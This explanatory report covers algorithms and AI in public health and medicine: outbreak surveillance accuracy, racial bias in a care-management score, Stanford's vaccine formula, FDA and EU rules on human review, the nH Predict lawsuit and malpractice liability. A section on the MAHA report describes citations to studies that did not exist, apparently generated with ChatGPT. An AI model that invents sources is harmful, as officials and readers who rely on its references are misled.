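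Researchers get much lower figures when they start from an independent record of outbreaks. In *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, EIOS and a similar system, HealthMap, picked up only 22 of 238 outbreaks (9%) within two weeks of their onset. They found many more later, but in 15 of the 24 countries EIOS typically raised the alert more than halfway through the outbreak. The share of its alerts that were correct ranged from 0% in Costa Rica to 100% in Iran. Agencies that use EIOS need other sources for countries where it works poorly.

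Using several epidemic intelligence systems together can detect events that a single system would miss. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems* tested older systems on bird flu events from March 2010. Their individual sensitivity ranged from 38% to 72%, but their combined sensitivity was 93%.

Early warning can still be valuable. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that South Korea's disease control agency found 425 events in 99,945 articles over five months of 2023. The agency detected eight of them an average of 20 days before WHO officially listed them. These eight show that the method can provide earlier warning, but not how many events the agency missed.

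False alerts mostly take up staff time. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) screens over 2 million pieces of information a year. In 2024 it detected 1,418 potential signals and recorded 150 events, of which 92 were substantiated, according to PAHO's *Epidemic Intelligence*. Even after this filtering, about four in ten events were not confirmed as threats.

### Letting AI do more of the filtering

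In October 2025, the EIOS Newsletter announced a new version of the platform with added AI. The German and Korean figures date from 2023, so they do not show how well the new version works. Neither evaluation tested an LLM.

An agency with an LLM might be tempted to search more widely, because the LLM could read all 35,546 articles and pass on a short list. But staff would find it hard to tell which articles it had wrongly discarded. If it discarded 34,000 articles and staff found no signal in a random 1,000 of those, up to about 0.3% of the discarded articles, or around 100, could still be relevant. That result would not be very reassuring, because the whole set contained only 16 of the team's signals.

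A better test would include early articles about past outbreaks, in several languages, and count how many the LLM forwarded. The agency should choose outbreaks that began after the model's training data ended, because the model may recognise a famous earlier one. It could then run the LLM alongside the officer for a few months and compare what each flagged with the outbreaks that countries later confirmed.

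### A score that decided who got extra help

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that a large American hospital used to choose patients for a care-management programme. The programme gave people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments.

The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically. For the rest of the top 45%, the hospital gave each patient's doctor some background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling the patient.

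Cost was a poor substitute for need. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had worse access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score as a white patient. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

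The doctors could have corrected some of this by enrolling the sickest of the patients they considered. The researchers compared actual enrolment with simulated alternatives to measure how much the doctors corrected. They used a second model, which predicted active chronic conditions, to estimate how sick each patient would be.

| How patients are chosen | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
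| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| The sickest among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| The sickest, whatever their score | 29.2% |

Doctors' discretion raised the share by at most 0.9 percentage points, about a tenth of the increase possible without changing anyone's score. Even that difference could be due to chance. Doctors may not have been responsible for all of the shortfall, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as where a patient was registered and whether they had been continuously insured.

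It was also hard for the doctors to notice the problem, because each considered only their own patients. The usual accuracy check would not have revealed it either, because Black and white patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs.

Changing what the software predicted worked far better, and it did not depend on doctors reviewing patients more carefully. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When the researchers and the manufacturer combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84%.

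### Stanford's first vaccines

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine ranked its staff for its first COVID-19 vaccines. Only seven of its 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who were seeing COVID patients every day, made the list. The list included some senior faculty who had worked from home since March, according to a letter from the residents quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2020).

The algorithm that Stanford's leaders blamed was a simple formula. People had written all its rules, as Ross and Brodwin (2020) explain in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*. The AI Incident Database records that it gave each person up to 3.48 points in total, based on age, job features and state health guidelines. Government Technology reports that staff aged 65 and over or 25 and under got points for age, and that jobs and departments got points based on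 how common COVID-19 was in them.

Most residents fell between the two age groups. They also apparently had no assigned location in the hospital, according to an NPR report quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Algorithm Decided To Vaccinate Only Seven of Its Frontline COVID-19 Workers*. The formula could therefore miss their exposure on the wards. A 68-year-old senior doctor seeing patients only by video could rank well above them.

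People approved this plan, but their approval did not protect the residents, for several reasons. Each rule was defensible by itself, since older people were more likely to die and some departments did see more infections. The fault was visible only in the results, and only if someone sorted the list by job. A ranking can also look fair across a whole workforce but leave one group out of the first batch.

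Andrew Beam, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed staff to ask their job, age and level of training, and quickly seen who would get a vaccine. The developers may have thought such a test unnecessary because the formula was simple and they understood every factor in it.

The residents wrote that, as they understood it, Stanford had identified the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the vaccination plan before releasing it later that week. If so, better detection would not have been enough. In Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020), the residents' council blamed residents' lack of representation in decision-making and oversight. A resident involved in the decision would have had a strong reason to insist on revising the plan.

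After protests, Stanford apologised and adopted a method that gave more weight to exposure in clinical settings, as The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020) reports.

### Studies that did not exist

AI can also influence policy through the documents that officials read. In May 2025, the US government published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic illness in children, from a commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. It cited more than 500 studies and other sources. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* found that seven of them did not appear to exist.

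The false citations in the MAHA report are well established. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written a paper listed under her name, and the journal issue named in the citation did not contain it. The report also misdescribed real research, citing a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep. Accounts differ on the count. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, attributes four of the seven faulty citations to nonexistent papers and three to misdescribed ones.

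The use of AI is strongly suspected but not confirmed. The Washington Post found the term "oaicite" in some of the report's web addresses, and ChatGPT users have reported seeing the same term in its output. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, told Tuquero that citing several nonexistent papers is a hallmark of AI. Law360's *MAHA Report's Fake Citations A Red Flag For Experts* says that the White House referred the question to the health department, whose spokesperson did not answer it. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded a site that tracks retracted papers, said that nobody outside could know for certain.

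The web addresses are good evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find or format at least some references. They do not show whether AI wrote any of the report's claims, or what review the draft went through. Any review failed to catch references that anyone could have disproved by looking up the journal issue.

The corrections suggest that the errors were more than "formatting issues", as the White House had called them. The original report said that doctors overprescribed drugs in 25–40% of mild asthma cases, citing a nonexistent paper. The corrected version dropped the figures, said only that there was evidence of overprescribing, and gave other claims new sources. Finding a source for a claim after publishing it is a poor way to correct a report, because the person searching may favour studies that agree with the claim.

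### Controls within an agency

An agency that uses AI should name the person who chooses the AI's aim and the person who can stop its release. In a video described by BigDATAwire (2020), the director of Stanford's ambulatory care team told protesters that "our algorithm…clearly didn't work". A named official would have had to explain why nobody delayed the plan and, if it was meant to favour preventing deaths over preventing infections, the reason for that choice.

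Publishing the method lets outsiders look for faults. The UK Health Security Agency publishes its outbreak detection method in *Epidemic intelligence scanning process*, which explains how its scientists detect, assess and communicate threats each weekday. If Stanford had shown its formula to staff a week earlier, a resident might have asked what happened to people without an assigned location. Publication would have helped the care-management patients less, because the software did not use race. The bias became visible only when researchers compared the software's scores with patients' health.

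The agency should carry out an impact assessment before anyone uses the tool. It would run the tool on real records, see which groups gain or lose, and compare the results with a measure of need that the tool was not built to predict. In an outbreak there may be no time for this, so the agency should test its likely formulas in advance and check the final list by age, job, race and district on the day.

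For documents, someone has to check that each source exists and then that it supports the claim. For 500 sources, the first check takes about 17 hours at two minutes each, and reading enough to do the second takes 125 hours at 15 minutes each, or about three working weeks for one person. An agency that doesn't have three weeks should cite fewer sources. Software can do much of the first check, but it would not necessarily detect that a study of college students provides little evidence about children.

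People also need a way to appeal while a mistake can still be corrected. A hospital with 5,000 doses could hold back 100 for staff whom the formula had wrongly ranked low, and give someone the power to release those doses within a day. If most appeals came from one group, the hospital would know to change the formula as well.

Appeals work best for people who know about the decision and can organise. Stanford's medical residents could talk to each other, protest and attract reporters. A patient whose score was too low for care management had no list to check and might never have heard of the programme, so the agency has to look for these patients itself.

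## What the law requires of human reviewers, and who is liable

Current rules on human review mainly cover what the software shows a doctor, what training she has and whether she makes the final decision. Few cover how much time she has, so she could comply with most of them without having time to catch a difficult mistake. At two minutes each, reviewing 200 AI recommendations would take her six hours and 40 minutes.

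### Decision support outside FDA regulation

In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device, so developers can sell it without first showing the FDA that it works. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
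2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It aims to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software that looks for cancer on mammograms fails the first criterion, and a chatbot that advises patients fails the third. The fourth criterion makes the clinician the main safeguard for everything the FDA leaves unregulated.

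The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The current version, issued on 29 January to replace one from 6 January, recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the software identify the data it needs and flag anything missing or unexpected in the patient's record.

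Vancomycin software could display the patient's weight, the latest creatinine result with its date, and the dosing formula. In two minutes, a reviewer could notice that the creatinine result was three days old, but could not read the validation studies and judge whether the patients in them resembled this one. But the fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so exempt software does not become a device because a hospital leaves no time for review.

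The first of three changes in the January guidance concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA expected a list of options, even if only one made clinical sense. It now accepts a single recommendation, such as a particular antibiotic, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes such software as potentially exempt. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains more precisely that the FDA still reads the statute the same way but has chosen not to enforce it here. A future FDA could therefore reverse that choice without a new law. A single recommendation is quicker to review than a list, but it gives a hurried doctor no alternatives to compare it with.

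The FDA also moved its discussion of urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. It thinks a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that estimates a patient's general risk of a heart attack or similar event may therefore go unregulated, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours is regulated. The FDA's discussion of urgency does not cover the doctor whose schedule gives her two minutes per case, since the patient's condition may not be urgent.

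The FDA also moved automation bias to the fourth criterion, arguing that urgency makes it worse. Cooley objects that the agency still cites only a 2004 aerospace article in support. The trials of clinicians would have been better evidence of the bias, but they show that it also occurs outside emergencies. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and those who received flawed advice still did much worse. Regulating software for urgent decisions therefore leaves much of the problem unaddressed.

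The FDA changed the guidance without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual. The guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one method a developer might describe. Covington points out that this leaves developers of chatbots for clinicians unsure how to meet the criteria. An LLM can cite a guideline, but the citation does not show how the LLM reached its answer.

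### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties on both the developer and the hospital. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The table compares the abilities Article 14 lists with what a doctor could do in two minutes.

| The person must be able to | With two minutes per case |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Training can explain the limits, but a fault that shows only across many patients will escape her |
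| Stay aware of automation bias | She can be aware of it and still be misled |
| Interpret the output correctly | Feasible for a familiar risk score, harder for a long answer from an LLM |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | One click may reject it, but working out the right answer takes longer |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | Feasible if she knows when to use it |

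Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). An overworked doctor could argue that "support" includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum time per case, so a regulator or court would have to decide.

Hospitals must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. If the logs showed that reviewers accepted most recommendations within five seconds, a hospital would struggle to claim that its oversight was effective. The fine for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

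They wrote in June 2026, when these duties were due to start that August. The EU then postponed them in an amending law, the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for a list of high-risk uses that includes triage of emergency patients, and the second is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. Until the relevant date, hospitals have no duty under Article 26 to provide competent and supported reviewers, though EU medical device law still applies.

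### State rules on denials, messages and therapy

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has applied to health insurers in the state since January 2025. Insurers may use AI to help process a request for care, but only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or change the care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

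The Act requires more from a reviewer than a signature. Two minutes might be enough to see that a request for a scan duplicates one from last week, but not to read the record of a 90-year-old who has spent three weeks in rehabilitation. However, the Act sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could name a qualified reviewer for every denial and still give her too little time to meet the Act's requirements.

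Under another California law, AB 3030, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must tell them so and explain how to reach a person. This requirement does not apply to messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

A doctor can read a short message in two minutes, though checking it against the patient's record may take longer. Patients tend to trust the same advice less when it carries an AI label, so exempting reviewed messages from the label gives clinics a reason to have someone read each draft. But if the doctor only skims the draft, the patient gets a message that wasn't carefully reviewed, with no warning that it came from AI.

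Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning some uses of AI outright. Nobody in the state may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling, and for some supporting tasks. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts, though they could still do so in two minutes. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk with clients therapeutically, even if they review its work. The law has less effect on people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot not advertised as therapy.

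Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from suggesting that their advice comes from a licensed health professional, and Texas has required providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review a denial based on medical necessity and use independent judgement.

### The dispute over nH Predict

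A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer, concerns whether its clinicians made the decisions it had promised they would make. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate and another family sued in November 2023.

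The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million other patients. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used it in place of physicians' judgement. Optum, the UnitedHealth division behind the tool, denies this. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, a spokesperson says the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and that coverage decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

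The patients had Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the federal health coverage for older people. The court dismissed several claims because federal law overrides state law in this area, so a law like California's might not have helped these families. The court let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

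Some of the most damaging allegations concern pressure on staff. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the news site STAT that managers aimed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For one patient with a projected stay of 20 days, that would be less than five hours either way. The target may have applied to an average across patients, but an employee who had to meet it would still have had a reason to follow the prediction.

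The often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate has much weaker support. It comes from the share of appeals that patients won, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, if 100,000 patients received denials, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. That would be a good reason to examine the other 99,800 denials, but it would not show how many of them were wrong, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

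In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could show how its reviews worked in practice. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers staff evaluations and pay, the work of the company's AI Review Board, and the purpose of nH Predict, including whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code, but that may matter little because the code could not show whether a medical director felt free to disagree. It would help more to know how long reviewers spent on each case, how often they departed from the prediction, and what happened to those who did.

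The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its nH Predict tool. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but other changes in the same years could have contributed to the increase.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The plaintiffs argue that they paid premiums for a human review that the tool replaced (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). On 1 September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) also extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose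 other new dates. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class-action status and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, but both dates may now change.

Humana faces a similar class action over the same tool. Cigna faces one over a different system, which allegedly let licensed doctors approve denials in batches, at about one per second, without reviewing the claims.

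### Four outcomes for a doctor

To win a malpractice suit in the United States, a patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and that this caused an injury.

| | The doctor follows the AI | The doctor overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right and suggests a reduced dose | The care was sound, so a claim would probably fail even if the patient did badly | She gives a full dose and the patient is injured. The record shows that she rejected the right answer |
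| The AI is wrong and suggests a full dose | The patient is injured. The claim depends on whether a careful doctor would have noticed | The patient gets the right dose and has no reason to sue |

A doctor doesn't benefit legally from catching an AI error, because a patient who avoids harm has no reason to sue. If she overrides good advice, the software's record can be used as evidence against her. She could defend herself by recording a reason, such as an infection severe enough to justify the risk of a different dose, but with two minutes per patient she might find it easier to accept the recommended dose.

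Doctors can be liable for following an AI's wrong advice. If an AI recommended too high a dose and a laboratory result on the same screen showed kidney failure, a jury could find that a careful doctor would have reduced it. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that, under current law, doctors are safest if they use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. Using it only this way gives up much of the benefit of an AI whose advice is better than the doctor's own judgement.

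The standard of care can change. Tambone and colleagues propose the term "professional exigibility" for the question of when a proven AI tool is established, accessible and integrated enough that patients can reasonably expect a doctor to consider it. If the dosing software reached that point, a doctor who never opened it might have to explain why.

### What mock jurors decided

Few malpractice cases over AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge scenarios in which a patient was harmed after a physician accepted or rejected an AI's advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted its advice more favourably. Physicians who gave standard care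 after rejecting the AI's advice to give unusual care got no similar benefit. Participants seemed to value both standard care and agreement with the AI.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 participants to read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

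| | No AI | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants blamed the radiologist more if the AI had found the problem. If the AI had also missed it, they did not clearly blame the radiologist less than when no AI was used. Participants were more lenient when told how often the AI was wrong, most clearly in the brain bleed case.

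The percentages do not predict verdicts. Participants read short summaries alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with one another, and many malpractice claims end in a settlement. But a radiologist who believed the percentages would have a reason to act on every finding the AI marked. This might help patients by preventing mistaken overrides if the AI were very accurate, but it would mean more needless scans and biopsies if the AI were weaker. A hospital could reduce the pressure on radiologists by recording how often the AI's findings turn out to be false alarms, so that a jury could hear that rate too.

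### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although they had limited control over it. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems they were using.

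The doctor with 200 recommendations a day could easily end up in this position. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and she corrects 40% of its errors, she will approve about 1.2 wrong recommendations a day, or around 260 in a year of 220 working days. Most will probably do no harm, but when one does, the record will show that she approved it, and the developer can point out that the software gave her everything she needed to check it. The fourth FDA criterion may strengthen that argument, because the developer avoids regulation by designing the software so that she can review its recommendations.

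Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, has asked whether it is fair to place this responsibility on physicians. That depends partly on what the doctor could have done. If she saw a new laboratory result and approved a dangerous dose anyway, it is fair to hold her responsible. It is much less fair if the software used an old result without showing its date, or if the hospital knew that its doctors accepted nearly all of the software's advice and kept giving them more cases.

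### Developers, hospitals and insurers

Developers can correct a fault for every hospital at once, and they know best how they built and tested the software. Making them liable would give them a strong reason to find errors before release. The EU is moving towards this with a revised directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence. But developers do not control how old a hospital's laboratory data are or how many cases its doctors review. They might also charge more to cover the risk, or stop selling tools for the sickest patients.

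Hospitals choose the software and set doctors' workloads, so the strongest case is for holding them responsible when a review could never have worked. If a hospital had to pay for errors that its doctors had too little time to catch, it would have to weigh that cost against the savings from two-minute reviews. But a small rural hospital may be unable to test complicated software, and could face claims over faults it had no way to find. Mello and Neel Guha, in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools* (2024), advise hospitals to use their purchase contracts to make developers share the risk. Large hospital systems will probably get better terms than small ones.

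Liability insurers could spread the cost of claims and set conditions for cover, such as a yearly test of whether reviewers catch planted errors. A no-fault fund, perhaps financed by a fee on each AI tool, could pay injured patients without a trial over who was to blame. Patients would get money sooner, but nobody would have much reason to prevent errors unless the fee rose for tools and hospitals with bad records.

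A health insurer that uses AI to deny care chooses the tool, sets the reviewers' targets and saves money on each denial. The reasons for holding developers liable (they control the software) and hospitals liable (they control the reviewers' working conditions) both apply to the insurer.
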